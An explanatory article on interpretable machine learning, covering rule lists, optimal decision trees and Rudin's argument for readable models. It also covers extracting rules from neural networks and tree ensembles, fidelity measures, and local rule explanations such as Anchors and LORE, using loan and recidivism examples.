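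One published rule list first assigns a stroke risk of 58.9% to patients over 60 who are paralysed on one side of the body. Of the remaining patients, those with a cerebrovascular disorder have a risk of 47.8%, followed by those who have had a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke, at 23.8%. Two further rules identify groups with a risk of about 16%. For everyone else, the risk is 4.6% for those aged 70 or under and 8.7% for those over 70.

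| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average over all sampled lists | 0.775 |
| Random forest | 0.774 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 |
| Single Bayesian rule list | 0.756 |
| CHADS2, a score that doctors use | 0.721 |
| CART | 0.704 |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had a stroke than to a random patient who didn't. The single list ranks about two fewer of every hundred such pairs correctly than the random forest does. This gap is the accuracy lost by keeping the model readable, because the same method closes it by averaging thousands of lists (top row), which makes the model unreadable. CART is also readable and loses 7 points, but most of that loss comes from its greedy learning.

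### Coverage and overlap in the objective

CORELS lists are ordered, so overlap between their rules needs no penalty. Interpretable decision sets, which Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec introduced in 2016, are unordered, so their objective penalizes overlap between rules, whether or not the rules predict the same outcome. It also penalizes wrongly covered cases. It rewards a set for having few, short rules, for having at least one rule for every class, and for covering as many cases as possible with at least one correct rule. The user sets the weight of each term.

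Rules B (low income and a missed payment) and D (a new job and a large loan) from the earlier example can also be candidates for a rule set that reproduces the lender's refusals. Once B is in the set, adding D correctly covers only 56 more cases. The objective weighs that gain against penalties for one more rule, two more conditions, 4 wrongly covered applicants and an overlap of 40, so whether D is added depends on the weights. Because the objective penalizes overlap, a reader of the finished set seldom has to work out which of two rules applies.

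Angelino and colleagues point out that a rule list is equivalent to an unordered set when all its rules predict the same outcome. All three rules in the recidivism list predict a new charge, so their order doesn't affect the prediction.

### When a tree is too large to read

A full tree of depth $k$ has $2^k$ leaves, and each leaf is a rule with $k$ conditions. A full tree of depth 4 therefore has 16 rules of four conditions each, which fit on a page. At depth 10 it has 1,024 rules of ten conditions each, or 10,240 conditions in all. Few real trees are full, and some conditions on a path may be redundant, but even a tree a quarter of that size is too large for anyone to take in.

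An applicant refused by a decision tree needs to read only the ten conditions on their own path, and Rudin notes that even a large model can give short explanations of individual decisions. These explanations help the applicant somewhat, but they are of little use to a regulator who wants to know which people the tree refuses.

*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared optimal trees, found by exhaustive search, with greedy trees, built one split at a time. Across 109 real datasets, the optimal trees were smaller and more accurate on average. Earlier papers had disagreed about the accuracy gain, largely because some limited the depth of all the trees and others didn't. With enough data and no depth limit, greedy trees are at least as accurate as optimal ones, but they remain larger. When tree sizes were properly tuned, the optimal trees also overfitted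 less than the greedy ones, although some researchers had expected exhaustive search to overfit by picking up accidents of the training data.

### Rudin's case and the Rashomon set

Rudin wants readable models to replace explained black boxes wherever the stakes are high. Besides objecting to surrogates, she argues that people make more mistakes when using complicated models. COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms contain an error. With three inputs, as in the CORELS list, 3% do. A black box is also hard to combine with other information. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot tell whether to consider it separately.

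Her third reason comes from work on New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because engineers could read the simpler models, they noticed faults in the data and helped correct them, which improved predictions more than any change of algorithm did. A benchmark with a fixed dataset does not measure this benefit.

These advantages would count for less if readable models were much worse at prediction. Rudin's reason for expecting otherwise is the Rashomon effect, a name that the statistician Leo Breiman gave to the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ and $f^*$ is the best model, the Rashomon set contains every model with

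$$L(f)\le L(f^*)+\epsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\epsilon$. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise makes this set large. When the features leave the outcome partly to chance, the data cannot distinguish between many candidate models, and a large and varied set probably includes some simple ones.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) formalizes this in theorems, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains the main step. If every complex model has a simple model within a distance $\delta$ of it, then every ball of radius $\delta$ inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model. The set therefore has at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls of that radius that fit inside it.

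The argument depends heavily on the assumption about distance. If default depends on forty small influences that add up, there may be no five-rule list that comes close to a good model, so even a large Rashomon set may contain no short list. The argument is a reason to search for a readable model, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) passes on a rough test of whether the search is promising, which is to run several very different algorithms and see whether they perform about equally well.

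The simple model that can replace a complex one may also not consist of rules. Rudin counts generalized additive models as readable. These add up one curve per feature, and one of them won a prize in a 2018 competition on credit data from FICO, where black boxes did no better. That result supports her case against black boxes but is little evidence that rule lists can replace them.

### Where the accuracy gap stands

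Nobody in this debate proposes applying rule lists to raw pixels. Rudin agrees that sparsity makes no sense there and suggests other kinds of interpretable network for images. Her 2025 paper also acknowledges that complex neural networks dominate vision and language, which she describes as problems with little noise because, for example, a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. She writes that such networks have achieved little on noisy problems and cannot achieve more.

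Tabular foundation models test that claim. These are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, and they can make predictions for a new one without further training. Until recently, the strongest models for tables were ensembles of boosted trees. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that its developers' foundation model beat boosted trees tuned for an hour, but the developers built the benchmark themselves from proprietary data. Others have since found an advantage too. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives TabPFN an average score of 0.854 over 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program.

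Loan default is a very noisy outcome, yet *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) finds that TabPFN-3 has a higher average AUC than CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, on 13 of 14 datasets. If the two models were equally good and the datasets independent, a result this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times. Rudin's claim that elaborate networks cannot improve performance on noisy problems therefore looks too strong, although a consistent advantage can still be small. The advantage is also not universal. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beats XGBoost on a diabetes dataset (0.842 to 0.828) but trails it on the intensive-care datasets MIMIC (0.792 to 0.819) and eICU (0.759 to 0.792).

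The performance gap between boosted trees and readable models is less well documented. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) repeats the common criticism that single trees overfit and become cumbersome when there are many features. This is fair for greedy trees, but evidence from van der Linden and colleagues suggests it is less so for optimal ones. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its neural network, designed to be interpretable, beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested but fell slightly short of XGBoost on several. That implies a real gap between the standard models and XGBoost on those datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods, including GOSDT, on 216 datasets. It found no stable ranking for classification, so a poor result from one readable method is weak evidence that another will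 also do poorly.

No study appears to have directly compared optimal trees or rule lists with tabular foundation models on the same data. Adding up the performance gaps from separate studies would not replace such a comparison, because the datasets and measures differ. The two kinds of model may also be useful together. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (2026) uses foundation models to propose conditions, from which CORELS and an older rule learner build classifiers. These classifiers predicted about as well as, or better than, those built from conventionally mined conditions.

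For now, a lender has to fit both kinds of model and compare them on held-out loans. Rudin has proposed two ways to make organisations do this for high-stakes decisions. One would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. That rule needs a definition of "equally well", and for a lender with a million applicants, a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy means 5,000 more wrong decisions. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which avoids the need for a definition.

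## How are rules extracted from a whole trained model?

A lender that keeps a complex classifier can still try to describe all the classifier's decisions with rules. Most research on this has focused on neural networks. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers that propose such methods, the earliest from 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, and the field has recently revived after a decline. Most of the methods suit only shallow networks.

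### Reading the weights or querying the model

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed the classification that most later surveys follow. It has five criteria, including the form of the rules, their quality and the amount of computation needed to extract them. Surveys mainly use another of the five, translucency, which is how much a method uses the network's internal structure.

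Decompositional methods extract rules from a network one unit at a time. Suppose a unit receives three yes-or-no inputs: low income with a weight of 3, a missed payment with a weight of 3, and a new job with a weight of 2. It switches on when the weights of the "yes" inputs add up to more than 4. No single input is enough, but any two are, so the unit's rule is "at least two of these three". Researchers call this an m-of-n expression. Once every unit has rules, the method substitutes the hidden units' rules into the output unit's rules until only the original inputs remain.

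This works neatly only if units behave like switches, and many have outputs between on and off. The search can also take a lot of computation, because a unit with $n$ yes-or-no inputs has $2^n$ input combinations. The extracted rule sets can be very long too. "At least five of these ten conditions" takes one m-of-n expression but 252 ordinary rules of five conditions each. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, report that in their earlier work, methods limited to ordinary rules typically produced sets far too complex to understand.

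Pedagogical methods query the network and learn rules from its predictions without using its weights, so they work equally well on boosted trees or any other model. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches by examining the units but writing rules that go directly from inputs to outputs.

Rule extraction has sometimes had purposes other than explaining a finished model. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik combined a network with rules experts had already written, trained it on data, and then extracted rules the experts could read.

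### How TREPAN grows a tree from queries

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, is the classic pedagogical method. It runs the training inputs through the network and replaces their true outcomes with the network's predictions. It then grows a decision tree much as C4.5 does, with a few important changes.

C4.5 finishes one branch before starting the next, whereas TREPAN always expands the node where it can gain the most fidelity. It scores each node $n$ by

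$$f(n)=\text{reach}(n)\times(1-\text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that 30% of applicants reach, with a fidelity of 90%, scores 0.03. A node with a fidelity of only 60% that 5% of applicants reach scores 0.02, so it has to wait.

An ordinary decision tree chooses each split using only the training cases that reach that node, and near the bottom there may be very few. TREPAN makes up the shortfall by generating new cases and using the network to classify them. In the published experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases for every split. It draws each feature at random from that feature's distribution in the training data and ensures that each case satisfies all the splits above the node. On the branch "income under 30,000", for example, every generated applicant has a low income. Because TREPAN draws the features separately, some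 applicants combine characteristics that rarely occur together. The same weakness affects the precision of Anchors rules.

TREPAN then finds the best single condition and tries to extend it into an m-of-n expression. Starting from "a missed payment", it can add "low income" and require either at least one of the two conditions or both. It keeps a change if the new split separates the network's predictions better, then tries to extend the expression further.

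TREPAN turns a node into a leaf once it has queried the network enough to establish, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the node's cases get the same prediction. A user can also limit the size of the tree. Craven and Shavlik allowed 15 internal nodes, as many as in a full tree of depth four. Sampling cannot prove that a rule holds for every possible input. Thrun attempted such proofs in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, using validity interval analysis.

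| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 nodes | TREPAN nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

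On all four datasets, TREPAN's tree predicted the true outcomes better than the C4.5 tree, although it had learned from the network's predictions, including the mistakes. The difference was statistically significant on every dataset except promoters. TREPAN's tree was probably more accurate because the network had already smoothed out some of the noise in the data and TREPAN could obtain as many examples as it needed.

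Node counts make TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are, because one m-of-n split may list several conditions. If each condition is counted separately, TREPAN's protein-coding tree is still much smaller than C4.5's (36 against 155), but its promoter tree is about twice as large (23.8 against 11.2). The networks were also tiny by today's standards, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units.

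### Selecting rules from a tree ensemble

A tree ensemble already consists of rules, but there are far too many to read. For example, 400 trees with eight leaves each contain 3,200 rules. Extraction therefore mostly means deciding which rules to keep.

RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008, turns each rule into a variable $r_k(x)$ that is 1 if the rule applies and 0 otherwise. It then fits a linear model:

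$$F(x)=a_0+\sum_k a_k r_k(x)$$

In RuleFit, a penalty on the rules' coefficients, known as the lasso, sets many of them to zero and so removes those rules. Each remaining rule contributes part of the prediction. "Income below 30,000 and a missed payment" might add 0.3 to an applicant's risk, and the reader has to add up the contributions of all the rules that apply. This resembles a feature attribution, except that each number comes with explicit conditions and applies to everyone who meets them. Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis (2022), in *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules*, point out that RuleFit aims to be an accurate and transparent predictor. It could therefore replace the ensemble, but it doesn't explain it.

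inTrees and SIRUS come closer to explaining the ensemble, because they extract a set of rules that approximates it. inTrees, which Deng published in 2018, shortens rules by deleting conditions that matter little and then selects a compact subset. SIRUS, published by Bénard and colleagues in 2021, keeps the paths that recur in many of a random forest's trees. Exact repetition would be rare with freely chosen thresholds, so SIRUS allows only a small number of cut points per feature. A path that occurs in many trees is less likely to be an accident of the sample, which helps to keep the selected rules stable when the data change slightly.

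### Several layers at once

Rules are harder to extract from deep networks. *NN2Rules* (2022) notes that decompositional methods have usually assumed a single hidden layer of sigmoid units. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) describes DeepRED, a 2016 method that extends the approach to several layers. It finds rules for each layer, then merges them all so that the final rules use only the inputs.

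The merging can greatly increase the number of rules. Suppose an output rule has three conditions on the last hidden layer, and any of five rules, each with three conditions on the layer below, can make each condition true. Substitution then gives 5³, or 125, rules with up to nine conditions each. Repeating this for one more layer turns each of these into as many as 5⁹ rules, for a total of up to about 244 million. Many can be dropped because they contradict themselves or duplicate others, but the method still has to process them.

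*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) introduced ECLAIRE, which avoids this chain. It uses all the hidden layers in parallel, learns a separate classifier from each, and combines the results into a single rule set. Its running time grows polynomially instead of exponentially. On six tasks, ECLAIRE produced fewer rules than earlier decompositional methods, and its rules were more accurate and more faithful. They also beat rules learned without the network's internals, which suggests that the hidden layers contain information useful for extraction. Producing fewer rules than DeepRED is a modest achievement, though, and doesn't guarantee that a person can read them all.

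### Merging local explanations into global rules

A third approach explains many individual predictions and then combines the explanations. GLocalX, published in 2021, starts from local rules and merges similar ones into fewer, more general rules.

CEGA, a method by Alkhatib and colleagues, applies an algorithm that shops use to find products customers buy together. It turns each local explanation into a list containing a class and the features that supported it, and the algorithm looks for items that often appear on the same list. CEGA then keeps what Alkhatib and colleagues call characteristic rules, which go from the class to the features instead of the other way round, such as "if the applicant is a good risk, they have no other payment plans". The usual quality measure for a characteristic rule is the probability of the features given the class, which is class recall, whereas for an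 ordinary rule it is precision.

One study compared CEGA with Anchors and GLocalX on 20 datasets, using boosted trees as the model. Anchors needed 9 to 842 distinct rules, with a median of about 100, while CEGA needed 3 to 20. On the Adult income dataset, CEGA's 7 rules reached a fidelity of 88%, compared with 91% for 378 Anchors rules and 85% for 23 GLocalX rules. Across all the datasets, CEGA and Anchors did not differ significantly in fidelity, and both did better than GLocalX. GLocalX's rules covered less than half of the inputs on 12 of the 20 datasets, whereas CEGA's nearly always covered more than 90%.

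CEGA's rules are less simple than these counts suggest. Alkhatib and colleagues combined them with naive Bayes to make predictions, and a reader could hardly do that probability calculation in their head. The rules are also easy to misread. For a German credit dataset, one rule links bad risks to the credit history "all paid" with a confidence of 95.3%, and another links them to "no credits/all paid" with a confidence of 100%. These are different values of the same feature, so they can't both describe nearly all bad applicants. CEGA computes confidence on the lists of explanations, and when an applicant lacks a value, it adds that value to the opposite class's list. So the percentage reflects how consistently the explanations treat a value as evidence for a class, not how many people in the class have it.

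*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) also looks for features that occur together in explanations, but builds ordinary rules from them. For each class, it uses an attribution method such as SHAP or LIME to mark the important features of each input. It then collects the sets of features that are important together for at least 1% of the inputs in the class. To limit their number, it drops any set that could gain another feature and still apply to the same inputs.

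For each remaining set, CFIRE draws the smallest box around the corresponding inputs, with a lower and an upper limit for every feature. If the box also contains inputs with other predictions, a decision tree divides it into smaller boxes. Each box is a rule, and a greedy search then picks a small number of boxes that together cover the class. CFIRE runs with three attribution methods and keeps the most accurate resulting rule set.

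The experiments covered 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. An explanation failed if its precision was no better than chance or if some class had no rule. CFIRE failed for 13 networks. Anchors failed for 564 when it could use only as many rules as CFIRE, and for 65 when it could use as many as it liked. With that freedom, Anchors matched the networks better than CFIRE on 8 of the 14 datasets, but usually with many more rules. On a home-equity loan dataset, it scored 0.89 with 68 rules, and CFIRE scored 0.86 with 14. (The score is F1, which combines precision and class recall in one number between 0 and 1.)

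CEGA did very badly in this comparison. Its F1 score was 0.29 on a dataset of spam emails and 0.09 on one of blood donations, compared with 0.90 and 0.86 in its developers' own test. The two tests used different settings for CEGA and different models (boosted trees in one, neural networks in the other). Each paper reported that its own method offered the best balance of fidelity and size, so a comparison by a third party would be stronger evidence than either.

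### Networks that turn into formulas

All these methods approximate a model that somebody trained without any thought of rules. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, instead trains networks that turn into logical formulas. Łukasiewicz logic, on which they depend, allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1:

$$x \text{ and } y=\max(0,\,x+y-1) \qquad x \text{ or } y=\min(1,\,x+y) \qquad \text{not } x=1-x$$

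A unit in such a network adds its weighted inputs and a constant, called the bias, then clips the sum to between 0 and 1. If it has two inputs with a weight of 1 each, a bias of −1 makes it compute "and", and a bias of 0 makes it compute "or". A weight of −1 negates an input, and a weight of 0 removes it. If every unit has weights and a bias of this kind, the formula and the network are the same function, so fidelity is 100% by construction.

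Ordinary training produces fractional weights, so the hard part is pushing them towards −1, 0 or 1 without ruining the predictions. Leandro tried three training methods on six datasets, with ten trials each. Two of the methods always produced whole-number weights, but the resulting units usually matched no logical connective, so approximation is again needed to turn them into a formula. The third uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The units that perform this addition are always an exact "and" or "or" once their bias settles at −1 or 0. But one of the two statements they join is the layer's output, which may have no exact formula.

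In these experiments, Leandro reports only one formula that needed no approximation. It came from MONK-3, an artificial benchmark about robots, and amounts to "neither an octagonal body nor a blue jacket". It classified 97.2% of the test robots correctly, but this was a lucky run, since the average over the ten trials was 71.4%. A formula for heart disease with five variables was right for 85% of test patients, but this result may also be atypical. The training method that produced it scored 60.0% in all ten trials in the paper's summary, no better than always predicting the more common outcome, so the successful run does not seem to be among them.

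Even an exact formula may not read like an ordinary rule. Under these definitions, joining two statements that are each 0.6 true with "and" gives a statement that is only 0.2 true, so a reader has to do the arithmetic when the inputs are not simply true or false.

A rule can also describe a network exactly and still be wrong about the task. Leandro attributes the 2.8% of errors on MONK-3 to noisy labels, but only the benchmark's training data has noise. The extracted rule omits the second part of the true rule, which accepts any robot with a green jacket and a sword. It therefore misclassifies the test robots that have a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body. There are 12 of these among the 432 test robots, or 2.8%, which accounts for all the errors.

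### What 95% fidelity means

A surrogate with a fidelity of 95% on 1,000 of the lender's decisions misdescribes 50 of them. If the errors are spread evenly, about 15 concern the 300 refusals. If all 50 are refusals that the surrogate describes as approvals, its fidelity on refusals is 250/300, or 83%. If the model had refused only 50 people, a surrogate that approved everybody would still have a fidelity of 95% but would explain none of the refusals.

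In the comparison by Alkhatib and colleagues, the 88 Anchors rules for a bank-marketing dataset had a fidelity of 93% but an F1 score of 0.48. If the F1 score is an average over the two classes, as the figures suggest, always giving the more common answer would do as well as the 88 rules on both measures.

Cohen's kappa, which Kozielski and colleagues mention as a less common way to compare a surrogate with its model, corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often the model and the surrogate each refuse. In the example with 300 refusals, chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.88. The surrogate that approves everybody has a kappa of 0. Reporting fidelity separately for refusals and approvals is simpler, and more useful to an applicant who wants to know why the model refused them.

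A surrogate's fidelity to the model and its accuracy about the world also limit each other. If there are only two possible outcomes, then whenever the surrogate and the model disagree, one is right and the other is wrong. If the model is 90% accurate and the surrogate agrees with it 95% of the time, the surrogate's accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%. At 95%, every disagreement corrects one of the model's errors. The lender should then use the surrogate to make decisions, but as an explanation of the model it leaves out half of the model's mistakes.

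The same arithmetic gives a less favorable result for TREPAN. On the promoter data, the tree disagreed with the network in 14.3% of cases, and the network was 3 percentage points more accurate. The network must therefore have been right in about 8.7% of cases where the tree was wrong, and the tree right in about 5.7% where the network was wrong. Since the network made errors in 9.4% of cases, the tree reproduced only about 40% of them. The share was about 58% on the protein-coding data, 83% on the voting data and 90% on the heart disease data. This share matters to anyone who extracts rules to find a model's mistakes, and overall fidelity is a poor guide to it. For example, the protein-coding tree had a fidelity of 92.4% but missed about two in five of the network's errors.

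High fidelity also does not establish which features the model uses. Müller and colleagues show two rule sets with almost identical F1 scores that CFIRE produced for the same network, which predicts whether people will donate blood.

| Prediction | Rules based on LIME | Rules based on Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Will not donate | Total donated between 250 and 4,250 ml | Last donation at most 23 months ago, and first donation 2 to 98 months ago |
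| Will donate | Last donation 1 to 4 months ago, and total between 1,250 and 8,500 ml | Total between 4,625 and 8,500 ml |
| F1 | 0.899 | 0.895 |

The time since the last donation is used to help identify donors in one rule set and non-donors in the other. If someone has given 5,000 ml in total, first donated 60 months ago and last donated 10 months ago, no rule in the first set applies to them, while both rules in the second set apply and contradict each other. The scores are no basis for preferring either set as a description of the network.

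Kozielski and colleagues try to make surrogate rules better reflect how the model reaches its predictions. They give the rule learner a ranking of the features that most influence the model, and it builds its conditions from those features. The ranking has to come from a feature-attribution method. Different methods can rank the features differently, and any errors in the attribution carry over into the rules.

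## How is a single prediction explained by a rule?

A lender often needs to explain only one decision. Two widely cited methods for finding a local rule appeared in 2018. Anchors builds a rule one condition at a time and tests each version on the model. LORE trains a small decision tree on inputs similar to the one being explained and takes the rule from one of the tree's branches.

### Searching for an anchor

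An anchor is a rule that holds for the explained input and reaches a chosen precision $\tau$ with high probability. Among the rules that qualify, Ribeiro and colleagues look for the one with the highest coverage:

$$\max_A\ \text{cov}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr[\text{prec}(A)\ge\tau]\ge 1-\delta$$

They set $\tau$ to 0.95 and $\delta$ to 0.05. Checking every rule is usually impractical, because an input with 20 features allows over a million combinations of conditions, and measuring the precision of each takes many queries to the model.

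The applicant from the first example earns 24,000, has missed a payment and has spent six years in the same job. Suppose the requested loan is 14,000, more than half a year's income. Anchors sorts numerical values into bins beforehand, and a candidate condition requires a feature to stay in the applicant's own bin or category. Suppose this gives four candidates:

| Condition | Coverage | Precision |
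|---|---|---|
| Income below 30,000 | 40% | 65% |
| A missed payment | 20% | 81% |
| Loan of more than half a year's income | 35% | 60% |
| At least six years in the same job | 30% | 15% |

The search starts from the empty rule, which covers everybody and has a precision of 30%, the share of applicants the model refuses. It then tries adding each condition. To test "income below 30,000", the method takes random rows from a validation dataset, replaces their income with one that meets the condition, and runs the model on them. The share of refusals among these altered applicants estimates the rule's precision. For simplicity, we assume that these estimates converge on the figures in the table.

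Testing every candidate equally often would waste queries on those with low precision. Ribeiro and colleagues instead treat choosing the best one as a multi-armed bandit problem, like finding the slot machine that wins most often. Here, a win means that the model still refuses the altered applicant. An algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. In every round, it samples the candidate with the highest estimate (the leader) and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops when that upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance, set to 0.1.

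After 20 queries each, "a missed payment" might have an estimate of 80% and an interval from 58% to 92%, and "income below 30,000" an estimate of 65% and an interval from 43% to 82%. The upper bound for income is 24 points above the lower bound for missed payments, so sampling continues. After 100 queries each, the intervals might be 72–88% and 55–74%. The difference is now 2 points, which is within the tolerance. The job condition falls so far behind that it needs only a few queries. (These are ordinary 95% intervals. Those in KL-LUCB are wider, because they have to hold throughout the sampling.)

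A greedy search would keep only "a missed payment" and extend it. Adding the low income gives rule B, which has a precision of 98%. The algorithm then queries the model until B's interval lies entirely above or entirely below 95%. By the ordinary one-sided test used earlier, a rule with a precision of 98% needs about 200 queries, one with 96.7% needs about 500, and one with 95.5% needs about 5,000. Rules close to the threshold therefore take far more queries to judge.

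Greedy search can't undo its first choice, and it ignores coverage. Beam search fixes both problems by keeping several candidates in each round, ten in the published settings. It therefore keeps all four single conditions, and the second round also tests "income below 30,000 and a loan of more than half a year's income". Suppose this rule covers 180 of the 1,000 applicants and the model refuses 174 of them. Its precision of 96.7% passes the test, and its coverage of 18% is higher than B's 15%. If no other pair covers more than 18%, the search ends, because adding conditions can't raise coverage.

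The applicant is therefore told about the income and the size of the loan but not the missed payment. Rule B is more precise, but precision above the threshold does not affect the objective.

The tolerance of 0.1 is generous, since it lets the search keep a candidate up to ten percentage points less precise than the best one. This can make the rule longer or narrower than necessary, but the rule must still pass a separate test against the precision threshold.

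In principle the search can always find a rule that meets the precision threshold, because a rule that lists every value of the input is trivially precise. Binning removes this guarantee, since applicants in the same bins can get different decisions. According to Alibi's documentation, if no rule meets the threshold, the program returns one that falls short, so users have to check the reported precision. Alibi also returns examples of altered inputs that satisfy the rule but get a different prediction, which show where the rule fails.

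### Precision and coverage in 2018

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a study with 26 people. They also ran a test with simulated users on three datasets about income, repeat offending and loans. A simulated user received the explanation of one validation input and applied it to a separate test set. If the explanation was an anchor, the user made predictions only for inputs that met all its conditions.

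It is less obvious how people would apply a LIME explanation to new inputs, so the experimenters simulated two kinds of LIME user. The naive user applied the weights to every test input. The tuned user made a prediction only if the linear explanation gave a probability above a cutoff, which the experimenters chose so that the user's precision matched that of anchors.

| Data | Model | Anchor precision | Naive LIME precision | Anchor coverage | Tuned LIME coverage |
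|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Income | Boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Income | Neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Recidivism | Logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Recidivism | Boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Recidivism | Neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans | Logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
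| Loans | Boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans | Neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Two of the anchor precisions in the table are below 95%. The table reports precision on real test cases, while the guarantee applies to altered inputs, so these results don't contradict it.

Neither method had a clear advantage in coverage. Tuned LIME covered more in five of the nine comparisons and anchors in four, including all three on the loan data. The experimenters set the tuned LIME user's cutoff by looking at the test set, which a real user couldn't do. The right cutoff ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed widely between models on the same data. The results therefore show that a reader can tell where an anchor applies without tuning anything, but not that anchors are broader than linear explanations.

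These results are for models from 2018, and the neural network had only two layers of 50 units. They also show that a single anchor may explain little of a model's behavior. On the recidivism data, the average anchor for the neural network applied to about one person in ninety.

A reader who wants to understand more of the model needs several anchors that complement each other. Ribeiro and colleagues choose them greedily, starting with the anchor that covers the most validation inputs and then repeatedly adding the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered. In the loan example, the income-and-loan-size rule is chosen first because it covers 180 applicants. If 80 of B's 150 applicants are already covered by that rule, B adds only 70.

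This objective is submodular, so an anchor adds less the more anchors are already selected. Greedy selection is therefore guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage with the same number of rules. For the boosted trees on the recidivism data, ten selected anchors covered about 50% of the test set. Ten average anchors would cover 48% if they didn't overlap, so the selected ones must have overlapped very little or been broader than average.

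### LORE and the rule for a different outcome

An anchor explains why the model refused an applicant but not what would have to change for an approval. A counterfactual rule describes that change. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, which produces both kinds of rule from the same decision tree.

LORE first generates about 1,000 artificial neighbours of the explained input, half with the same prediction and half with the opposite one. It uses a genetic algorithm, which starts from copies of the input, changes some values at random, swaps values between copies, and keeps the fittest results for the next of ten rounds. For neighbours with the same prediction, the fitness of a candidate $z$ is

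$$I[f(z)=f(x)]+(1-d(x,z))-I[z=x]$$

where $I$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. An exact copy of the input scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A neighbour at a distance of 0.1 scores 1.9 if it gets the same prediction and 0.9 if it doesn't. For the other half, the first term rewards the opposite prediction. The result is a dense cloud of points on both sides of the nearby decision boundary, and LORE trains a decision tree on them.

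In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, the model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The applicant's path through the tree gives the factual rule "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, then refuse". LORE then counts how many conditions the applicant fails on each path that ends in approval. On two paths the applicant fails only one condition. One of these paths requires an income above 900, and the other requires a different kind of job. Two more paths require changes to both age and another feature. LORE keeps the two paths that need only one change, so the applicant learns that an income just above 900 should be enough.

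The suggested changes may not be enough, because the counterfactual describes the tree and not the model. When Guidotti and colleagues made the suggested changes and queried the original models, the predictions agreed with the tree only 59% of the time, compared with 35% to 50% for simpler ways of generating neighbours. An applicant who followed the advice could therefore easily be refused again. An easy remedy is to query the model with the changed application before giving the advice.

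The tree's prediction can also differ from the model's on the input being explained, as it did in about 4% of cases in the same comparison. This can't happen with an anchor, because its predicted outcome is the model's own prediction.

Some counterfactuals are correct but useless. One of LORE's published examples changes the person's race to lower a high recidivism score. The factual rule can also contain race. In Pratesi's loan example in *Local Rule-based Explanation*, the bank refuses black applicants aged 25 or under with an income of at most 900. Such a rule should prompt an investigation but, like Rudin's surrogate for a rearrest model, it doesn't prove that the model uses race.

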